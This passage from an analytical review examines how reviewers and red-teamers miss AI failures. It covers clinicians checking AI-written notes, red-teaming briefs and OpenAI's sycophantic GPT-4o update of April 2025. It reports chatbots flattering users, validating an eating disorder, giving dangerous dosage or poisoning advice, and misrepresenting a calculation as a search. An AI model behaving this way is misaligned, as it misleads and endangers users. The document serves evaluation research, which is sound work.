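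Notes also repeat facts, which can hide an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 32% of the facts in its set of complete notes appeared in more than one place. In one example, the researchers deleted an important finding from the examination section, but the section still read normally and the doctor's conclusions further down still referred to the finding. A reader who remembers seeing the finding in the conclusions may not realise that it is missing from the examination section. No published study has measured how often people notice this kind of omission.

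The same paper collects the published figures on how well people detect errors in clinical text, which come from four sources. Three are Biro's experiment, a 2026 study of emergency radiology reports by Hui Shen and colleagues, and MEDEC, Asma Ben Abacha and colleagues' set of clinical texts with planted errors. The fourth is *CARE*, in which Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested clinicians on AI-written summaries.

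| Original study | Readers | Failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary-care doctors | False statements and omissions in drafted replies | Caught about a quarter to a third of each |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Omissions from summaries, with the source open | Found 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Missing words in radiology reports | Caught 42 to 92%, with an average of 61.8% |
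| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors | False statements only | Correctly judged whether a text had an error 69% and 81% of the time |

The rows are not comparable. The radiologists could detect the missing words from the report alone. The last row gives the rate of correct answers, including those about texts with no error, rather than the share of errors caught.

Only a comparison within one study can show whether omissions are harder to notice than false statements, and the two available comparisons give little support to the idea. Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, but this is weak evidence because there were only four faulty drafts and the omissions may have been more serious than the false statements. Without assistance, Bedi's clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. This comparison is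 also rough, because highlighting and editing are different actions. Omissions may well be harder to notice, all else being equal, but nobody has shown this for people checking clinical text.

AI judges, by contrast, do much worse with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. These results are not evidence about human attention, but a clinician who sees that an AI judge has passed a note may stop looking for the omissions that the judge is bad at detecting.

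### Clinicians told to look for omissions

In Bedi's experiment, three clinicians who also co-wrote the paper were asked to look for omissions. They read each summary beside its source, highlighted important source sentences that the summary left out, and edited the summary. In the 38 of 75 reviews they did without help, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes per review and still missed about half of the omissions. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%.

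Part of the miss rate may reflect disagreement about which sentences matter. An AI model decided which sentences counted as important omissions, and only 15% of the roughly 33 sentences that clinicians marked per review were on its list. The reading times imply that a source had roughly 80 sentences, so someone who marked 33 of them at random would find about 40% of the omissions. The clinicians found 50.4%, which is not far above that, so their score is weaker evidence of what they noticed than it first appears.

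In the other 37 reviews, an AI system flagged source sentences that seemed important and missing. Bedi and colleagues report that coverage rose to 79%, but this includes every omission the system flagged, whether or not the clinician noticed it. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance.

The flags also provide a small test of whether pointing out some failures makes people miss others. The system flagged 56.7% of the omissions, which left 43.3% unflagged. The clinicians found omissions beyond the flags amounting to 22.3% of the total, so

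share of unflagged omissions found = 22.3 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 52%

With flags, the clinicians found about the same share of the unflagged omissions as they found of all omissions without flags. If the flags had made them neglect the rest of the source, this share should have fallen, unless the unflagged omissions were unusually easy to spot. Similarly, in Spadini's study, comments about one kind of bug did not clearly harm the search for other kinds. But with only three clinicians, a moderate drop could have gone undetected, and the flags pointed to the type of failure the clinicians were already looking for.

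Some health systems ask about omissions directly. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them on a form that named four error types: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented content and bias. A form like this prompts the reader to think about what is missing, but it can't show how many omissions the physicians overlooked, because nobody had planted any in the notes.

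### Who decides what counts as an error

A reader's miss rate depends on the list of errors used to measure it, and different checkers produce very different lists. In *One note in three*, between 28 and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in that paper, compared with 54 to 86% of scribe errors in published audits. *One note in three* argues that differences in method alone could explain disagreements this large.

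*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) reports two error rates for the same 100 AI-drafted notes, 35.2% from a first AI judge and 9.1% from a second. The researchers work for a company that sells clinical documentation software. The first judge had to mark any claim that nobody had stated directly in the consultation. It marked "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and a diagnosis of ulcer disease because the doctor had ordered tests for it without naming it. The second judge accepted synonyms and reasonable medical inferences.

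Besides using a new criterion, the second judge could look up medical terms and drug names, and it followed a five-step procedure that allowed it to call a claim invented only as a last resort. The drop therefore reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

Human annotators put the error rate at 10.4%. They would appear to have missed at least 70% of the errors (1 − 10.4 ÷ 35.2) if measured against the first judge, but might have missed none if measured against the second, even though their attention would be the same. The annotators and the second judge reported similar totals, but they may not have objected to the same claims.

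A lenient definition can also let real errors through. In the paper's sample consultation, the patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the AI-written note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the note implies he smoked about a pack a day, though he never said how much he smoked. A busy reader could easily mistake this for a translation into medical language.

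The other comparison in the survey concerns people more directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a five-country study by Henry Bergman and colleagues, all of them affiliated with the vendor whose scribe they tested. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. It would be easy to conclude that the clinicians missed three quarters of the faulty notes, but that is only true if every note the automated reviewer flagged really had an error. Let v be the share that did. If the clinicians raised no false alarms, and the automated reviewer flagged every note in which they found an error, then

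share of faulty notes the clinicians missed = 1 − 6.2 ÷ (24.4 × v)

The clinicians missed 75% of the errors if all the flags were right, 49% if half were, and almost none if only about a quarter were. In a separate study by Bergman and colleagues, ten outside clinicians agreed only weakly about which of an automated judge's flags were genuine (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the share of correct flags is hard to establish even with experts. Even if a gap were confirmed, it would still be unclear whether the clinicians overlooked the errors, didn't recognise them, or saw them and thought them too minor to count.

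### Attention, time and trust

Few of the misses in these studies meet the strict definition of inattentional blindness. Bedi's clinicians were looking for omissions. Biro's doctors were responsible for the whole reply, so finding errors was part of their task. That study's main results are also based on the doctors' edits, which don't show for certain what they noticed.

A looser form of inattentional blindness may still have played a part. A doctor who is thinking about a reply's tone and whether it answers the patient's question can write a courteous message without considering whether a detail in it is true. This would fit the cases in which doctors edited a draft but left the error in. But doctors who didn't know the right answer would also have left it in, as people who didn't know the reporting rules did in the experiment on emissions figures.

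Time pressure doesn't explain every missed error, since Bedi's clinicians spent over 11 minutes on a summary and still missed many omissions, but it could matter more in a clinic. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* notes that the New York system produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. Still, clinicians seem to read drafts before sending them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to AI drafts increased reading time but didn't change the time spent replying. The doctors kept the pleasantries and made substantive edits, but the extra reading time doesn't show that they checked the facts.

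Automation bias is the most likely explanation for the drafts that doctors in Biro's experiment sent unchanged, which make up between about half and two thirds of the failures. In the survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. But the experiment had no comparison group that was told a colleague had written the same drafts, and doctors also overlook faults in text written by people, as they did with the stray eye examination in a radiology report. Some of this apparent trust in AI may therefore be trust in any fluent medical prose.

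*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence of automation bias from research in which wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate. It also cites a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation. Clinicians may have overlooked those recommendations, trusted the system or agreed with them on reflection, and the count alone doesn't show which.

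Trust and shallow checking therefore probably caused more of the misses in Biro's experiment than inattentional blindness did. If so, a longer list of errors to look for would do little to help the doctors who sent drafts unchanged, unless it also led them to compare the draft with the patient's record.

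## Red-teamers given a list of harms to look for

Unlike doctors and raters, who check existing text, red-teamers help to produce the text they check, because the model responds to what they type. A red-teamer with a narrow brief can therefore miss a failure in two ways. They may never provoke it, just as the students who never plotted their data never had the gorilla in front of them. Or the failure may appear in the conversation and they may not notice it, which is closer to inattentional blindness, although red-teamers do expect models to fail.

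### How an exercise works and where failures get lost

Organisers of an exercise first write a brief, which often lists harms and sometimes says what testers may not do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods. Some briefs asked for any bad behaviour, others named a single risk, and testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. The red-teamer talks to the model and then fills in a form, which may require a yes or no, a score or a written report. Other people often label the conversations later.

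Suppose a red-teamer has to make a chatbot insult an ethnic group. The chatbot refuses, but when the red-teamer mentions a headache, it recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The failure appears only because the red-teamer mentioned the headache, yet the red-teamer may not notice or report it, just as a rater may not. A form that asks only about hate speech has no place to record the dosage error, or a vague feeling that something is off, which some of OpenAI's expert testers had before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The people who label the conversation later may also be judging it only for hate speech.

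The share of failures that reaches the developer is a product:

share reported = share provoked × share of those noticed × share of those recorded × share of those kept in labelling

If each of the four steps kept 70% of the failures, only 24% would get through all of them. A better form would raise the share kept at the third step but wouldn't help with failures that nobody provoked.

### From an open brief to an assigned rule

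Three red-teaming exercises from 2022 to 2024 gave their testers very different briefs. The models are long out of date, but the exercises' designs are still informative.

The AI company Anthropic gave its red-teamers a very open brief. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They saw a few example topics but could choose their own, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The crowdworkers briefly described their plan before each conversation, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated their success from 0 to 4 at the end. By their own ratings, about 35% of the attempts succeeded.

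Almost any harm counted under this brief, but the developer couldn't tell from any of these entries what the model had done wrong. The researchers therefore had reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations, about 3% of the total, and give each up to two of 20 tags. Reviewers were supposed to tag the harm the red-teamer was aiming for, so a different harm that turned up by accident could still go unlabelled. They often used the tag "Other", which Ganguli and colleagues take as a sign that no fixed list is likely to be complete.

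The open brief also left gaps. The models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text, yet the researchers found no attempts to make them write harmful programs. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' data. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some of them reused one template with a few words changed. They were paid per set of five conversations, which gave them a reason to do this. The researchers left code out of the brief to encourage creativity, and they say they don't know how best to balance specific instructions against creative freedom.

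DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a much narrower brief for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for the chatbot, such as not offering financial advice. They showed people one rule at a time and asked them to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The same person then judged whether it had. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations but do not state how many people took part. The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. The researchers did not normally check conversations against all the other rules, so a threat made to a tester working on financial advice could have gone unrecorded.

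Google DeepMind's later exercise, STAR, gave red-teamers equally specific instructions, but they could report a wider range of violations. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Software wrote a new brief for each conversation, specifying a rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the brief also specified a demographic group. Red-teamers chose their own topic and afterwards said whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule.

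| Exercise | People | Conversations | Brief | Where a failure outside the brief could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | Get any harmful output, on any topic | Almost any harm counted, but the form did not ask what it was |
| Glaese and colleagues | Not stated | 14,576 | Break one stated rule | Normally nowhere |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 225 | 8,360 | Break one stated rule, sometimes about a stated group | A question about other rules |

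The question about other rules may have caught a good deal. Among conversations that targeted a demographic group, red-teamers who belonged to that group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% and, apparently, any rule in 41%. For red-teamers from outside the group, the figures were 29% and 35%. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot broke only a rule that nobody had assigned:

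41% − 26% = 15% for members of the group

35% − 29% = 6% for other red-teamers

By this calculation, between a sixth and just over a third of the conversations with a failure contained only failures that the red-teamers had not been assigned to look for. A form like Sparrow's would not have recorded those failures. This reading is tentative because the paper labels the higher figures "Both", which elsewhere in the paper means the hate speech and stereotype rules combined, and because different people may have judged the two rates. The question also covered only rules in the company's policy, and the answers could include only failures that the red-teamers had noticed.

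After the red-teamers had finished, two annotators read each conversation but judged only whether it broke the assigned rule. They had no reason to report any other failure that the red-teamer had overlooked.

### Whether open briefs find more

Red-teamers are more likely to find a harm when their brief names it. Glaese and colleagues compared 538 conversations in which people tried to get a chatbot to break a specific rule about harm with 540 in which they tried to get it to break a general rule against any statement that could be considered harmful. Two raters judged each conversation against each rule. People assigned a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than people assigned the general rule were.

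The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people with the general brief seldom seemed to think of, even though their instructions listed it as an example. Listing a harm evidently draws less attention to it than assigning someone to look for it. A team that adds a tenth harm to a shared list may therefore get few extra attempts to elicit it.

Specific rules also make results easier to compare. Raters agreed more about whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it broke the general rule (0.37).

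With the general brief, however, red-teamers found harms that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues confirmed 19 of these among 566 conversations, or 3.4%. (They don't explain why this total is higher than 540.) In five, the chatbot gave advice on killing or poisoning people. In two, it failed to direct suicidal users to a helpline, and in another, it didn't warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming. Failures to act are easy to leave out of a list made up mostly of things a chatbot must not do.

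The researchers started with 36 conversations that might contain a new harm. In five of these, the red-teamer reported no harm, but both later raters did. Even with a broad brief, people sometimes overlook or excuse a harm in their own conversation. The researchers do not report how many of those five were among the confirmed 19.

The paper also does not report the same search of the 538 conversations in which people had a specific rule, although raters had judged those against the general rule too. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether unlisted harms were more common under the general brief or equally common under both. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because people with different briefs hold different conversations. One group might have provoked more harms or noticed more of them, and the paper does not state whether the researchers assigned the briefs at random.

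Weidinger and colleagues doubt that open briefs give broader coverage, arguing that people left to choose tend to look for familiar or easy failures. To compare exercises, they sampled up to 4,000 conversations from STAR, from Anthropic's exercise and from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, which also had a fairly open brief. They added real-life conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Software then sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity. The percentages below come from the published counts.

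| Conversations | In the source's three largest clusters | In the medical and wellness cluster | In the two clusters most common among flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open brief | 52% | 4% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON, open brief | 43% | 4% | 0.7% |
| STAR, directed brief | 56% | 14% | 1.3% |
| Flagged by users | 55% | 4% | 44% |

The first column gives little support to either side. STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated than Anthropic's, and DEF CON's were the most spread out. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets and did not run a controlled experiment. The exercises also differed in models, testers and incentives.

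STAR's rules led red-teamers to medical topics, and the medical column shows that they spent a far larger share of their conversations there than red-teamers with open briefs did. This would have given them more chances to come across a dangerous dose.

The last column is more worrying for both kinds of brief. The two clusters where users flagged the most conversations, one on advice and recommendations and one on software and image analysis, held 44% of the flagged conversations but hardly any of the red-teamers'. Part of the gap exists because users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, and because STAR did not let people upload documents. But red-teamers trying to provoke something shocking may also rarely hold the ordinary conversations in which users run into failures.

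When red-teamers with open briefs cluster on easy harms, lack of time may be as much a cause as vague goals. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped that broad goals would bring variety, but crowdworkers had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both an open brief and plenty of time, so the effects of the two causes cannot yet be separated.

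According to the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, specific instructions can bias people towards the issues the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones can produce findings of little relevance to real use. The survey recommends that organisers state in advance whether they want a few examples, a broad range of failures or an assessment of one particular risk, and that their reports name any important areas they knowingly left untested. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so a loosely structured exercise can still be useful.

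### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Official definitions of red-teaming include looking for failures that nobody has thought to list. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the things red-teamers should find. SC Media, reporting on a paper by Microsoft's red team, likewise describes finding new categories of harm as an advantage of red-teaming over standard tests.

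Most of the practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) saw their work as an open search for as many bad behaviours as possible, but they tended to classify what they found with narrow, ready-made lists that took little account of who would use the system or for what. A red-teamer who searches widely can still lose a failure at the labelling step if every finding has to fit a fixed category.

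A list of harms can also become less useful over time. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming in organisations, red-teamers often have to negotiate their plans with developers and clients, whose priorities limit the scope. When the people defending a system know the list in advance, they strengthen the system against those harms first, so red-teamers find fewer failures in the listed categories. The system has improved on those harms, but a developer who keeps using the same list will see failure rates fall even if unlisted harms are as common as ever.

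Some safety plans have no clear process for handling failures they didn't list in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the chip company NVIDIA at 10% for how its framework incorporates red-teaming findings, because the framework covered only risks the company had specified beforehand. The assessors recommended open-ended red-teaming, with a fresh analysis of related risks whenever it finds something new.

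The categories on a list can also be unclear. The Decoder describes a US government red-teaming report that officials never published. Some categories in the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology were reportedly too vague to be useful. A vague category limits what red-teamers look for without giving them a clear target.

Public reports seldom state both what red-teamers had to find and what else they found. In January 2026, the Singapore government agency IMDA ran a contest whose scoring system left out other findings entirely. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that over 80 people from 14 countries had three hours to extract secret pieces of text from simulated AI applications. There were seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. Everyone completed at least one task in each language, but only six people completed all 14.

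Red-teamers scored only by submitting the secret text, and the first person to solve a task earned the most points. Anyone who stopped to record an unrelated failure would have lost time and earned no points for it. Red-teamers could share observations in a feedback session afterwards, which included a discussion of the techniques that had worked. The published findings concern data leaks. That focus suits a contest about data leaks, but the absence of other harms from the report is not evidence that the applications had none.

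Only one of these recent studies varied the instructions while keeping everything else the same, and its red-teamers were AI models. Feffer and colleagues (2026) took five briefs written for people, including Anthropic's, and rewrote each in nine versions, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used each of the 45 resulting briefs to produce 100 attempts against each of five models, or 22,500 attempts in total. Briefs that named only a general area, such as physical harm, and briefs that named one exact harm both did better than briefs of intermediate detail. Briefs with examples tended to succeed more often, and briefs with explicit definitions of harm less often.

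The paper concludes that organisers design an exercise's coverage rather than discover it. That is plausible, but the main experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm came to light. Even the least detailed briefs named an area of harm, so none was fully open. An AI attacker's success is also weak evidence of what a person would notice along the way.

### Why coverage is not a miss rate

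A developer might report that red-teamers made 500 attempts to elicit each of ten harms. This shows which harms they looked for, but not how many failures they provoked without noticing, or how many the model would have produced if someone had tested for an eleventh harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that the team's instructions and make-up can strongly affect which risks an exercise covers.

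Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many failures there were to find. Other people can count the failures that appeared in a conversation by rereading the transcript with a broad instruction.

STAR nearly had these data. Its red-teamers said whether the chatbot broke any other rule, and the organisers kept the conversations. The organisers would only have needed annotators to judge a random sample against every rule, as Glaese and colleagues did for about a thousand conversations, and to note anything harmful that no rule covered.

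The result would depend on who reread the conversations. In STAR's conversations about hate speech, annotators who belonged to the targeted group judged the rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. A failure that no rereader recognises is not counted, which makes the miss rate look lower than it is.

Rereading can't reveal failures that nobody provoked. To count those, the organisers would have to plant failures in the model and leave them off the list. The Singapore contest also used planted secrets, but people knew to look for them. If the organisers assigned directed and open briefs at random, and counted how many planted failures each group provoked and how many it reported, they could tell whether a narrow brief limits what people try or what they report.

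One likely reason organisers don't collect such data is the labour involved. STAR's annotators judged each conversation against only one rule, and this took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the 1,614 hours red-teamers spent holding the conversations. When Glaese and colleagues had every rule checked, they gave each rater at most five rules per conversation to avoid tiring them.

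## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer may release a model even after reviewers notice and report a failure. This seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

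OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The flattery probably came from a combination of changes. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

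### What the checks before release could detect

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it was set up to detect | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared sets of prompts | Weaknesses in maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Answers that did not feel helpful, respectful or in line with OpenAI's principles | Some testers said the behaviour felt slightly off |
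| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not stated |
| A trial with a small number of users | Low ratings, a preference for the old model's answers, or changes in use | Users seemed to like the update |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they concentrated on malicious users rather than on people whom a chatbot might flatter into bad decisions. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the rival company Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so a suitable test was feasible.

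OpenAI also uses red-teamers, but only for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of products. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and it does not say whether any red-teamers tested it.

### What the testers noticed

The hands-on testing was the broadest check. OpenAI calls it a "vibe check" and uses it to catch problems that the other tests might miss. The testers were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so detecting it was part of their task, and overlooking it would not have been inattentional blindness in the strict sense.

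OpenAI has not published the testers' instructions. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. This could mean nobody told the testers to look for sycophancy, or that no tester reported it by that name. The second reading fits the sentence better, because the testers' concern with tone would explain what they reported but not what OpenAI had asked of them. OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts that anyone told the testers to concentrate on tone.

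The testers may also have been describing the same fault in different words. A tester could object to gushing praise as a change in tone, on grounds of taste, without asking whether the praise was true or how it might affect a vulnerable user.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously, describe a more specific warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found the update off, too eager to prolong conversations and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

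The two versions may be compatible. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the Slack discussion may have happened outside the formal testing. Alternatively, employees who knew how the release had turned out may have remembered a vague worry as a clear one, or OpenAI may have played down how clear the warning was. The company's records could settle the matter. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy.

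On either version, some testers sensed a problem before the release, and the people deciding on the release knew about their doubts.

### How the user trial outweighed the testers

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some testers had subjective misgivings about it. It released the update because users in a trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that trial users had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

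The trial was a poor way to address the testers' doubts because it measured success partly by users' ratings, which had also helped to train the update. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a measure.

The same formula that converts odds in the gorilla dataset study shows how little reassurance such a trial gives:

odds of sycophancy after a good trial = odds before × (chance of a good trial if the model is sycophantic ÷ chance if it is not)

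Suppose the testers' remarks implied a 50% chance that the update was sycophantic, and that a sycophantic update would do well in a user trial 80% of the time, compared with 60% for one that wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so a good result raises the probability of sycophancy from 50% to 57%. These figures are invented, but whenever users like flattery, a good trial should make a developer slightly more worried about sycophancy.

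OpenAI's decision had some justification. A company can't stop every release because a few people have a bad feeling, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often did, their remarks were weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight.

### Whether better instructions would have helped

The update was released mainly because the people making the decision didn't act on doubts the testers had reported, so inattentional blindness can explain only part of the case. Telling the testers to look for anything wrong would not have prevented the release, because their task was already broad and some of them had noticed something.

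A more specific instruction might have helped indirectly. If OpenAI had asked the testers to count the answers that praised a bad idea, they could have reported a number instead of a feeling, and a number might have had more influence in a discussion dominated by scores. This would matter most if OpenAI's version is right and the testers had only a vague sense that something was off. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the testers had already identified the fault but lacked the authority to stop the release.

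OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT after release is a clearer example of narrow assignments. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Like the students who never plotted their data, it missed the problem more because it did not look than because it overlooked something in view.

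Users complained about the flattery almost at once without any instructions, but it may not have been obvious to most of them. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the company would have received 5,000 complaints if only one user in 100,000 had complained. A handful of testers, however well briefed, can't match that number of people using the product.

OpenAI's safety researchers had similar difficulty getting another safety proposal acted on. They had worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a study of heavy ChatGPT use, and one idea from it was to suggest breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports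 of severe effects on some users.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

Restoring the earlier version, from late March, was only a partial remedy because it was sycophantic too, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but the company didn't want to lose the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

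In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said that behaviour problems, including problems with personality, could block a release even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. The company said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and would explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

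The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and introduced a test to measure the result. On prepared conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

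These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, and it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the test results came from the same kind of score, a careful reader might find that the models improved less than their scores did.

Public reporting on sycophancy has since become less prominent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the card for the August ChatGPT update have no separate section on it, although both include tests of emotional reliance in simulated conversations. OpenAI may still be running the sycophancy test internally.

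The company has also begun to look for failures that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replacing the old model's last answer in recent conversations with one from the new model. An automated audit then searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the audit would have caught the one new kind that OpenAI identified, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The company ran a similar audit on GPT-5.6 before release and found nothing new.

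This method might not catch sycophancy that builds gradually, because it replaces only one answer in a conversation that an older model has shaped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but it does not say whether those experiments covered sycophancy. In an outside test of eight models, *FIGS* (2026) found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after a model's first reply.

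It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking releases. In August 2026 it updated ChatGPT even though the new main model did worse on a self-harm test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 90.1% of the new model's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the version it replaced, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI went ahead with the update partly because trials with users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm.

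OpenAI again released a model with favourable results from a user trial despite a warning from another test. But this trial looked for bad replies, which is much more relevant than whether users liked the model. The self-harm test was also deliberately difficult, so its failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The new model still did better on it than the version from May. OpenAI published the decline and committed to investigating it, in keeping with its promise to be open about smaller updates.

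For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. The evaluation is part of OpenAI's protection against harmful cyber actions, so we can infer little from it about how the company would treat a tester's complaint about flattery. The commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the warning set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

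Sycophancy remains common in difficult tests. *FIGS* ran the eight models through 390 scenarios designed to test for it, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% with an ordinary system prompt. A prompt telling it to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%, but raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in 110 other scenarios, which tested whether the models could give appropriate validation. All eight models did worse on these scenarios with the accuracy prompt, and about half of the new failures were severe. A developer who counted only sycophantic answers would have considered the prompt a success.

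## Instructions that widen what reviewers notice, and how to test them

Unlike OpenAI's testers, many raters and red-teamers work from narrow instructions. The table shows eight ways a team could widen them for a rater who checks chatbot answers for rudeness.

| Design | Example | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "People who look for one fault often overlook others" | A few seconds | Most faults the warning doesn't name |
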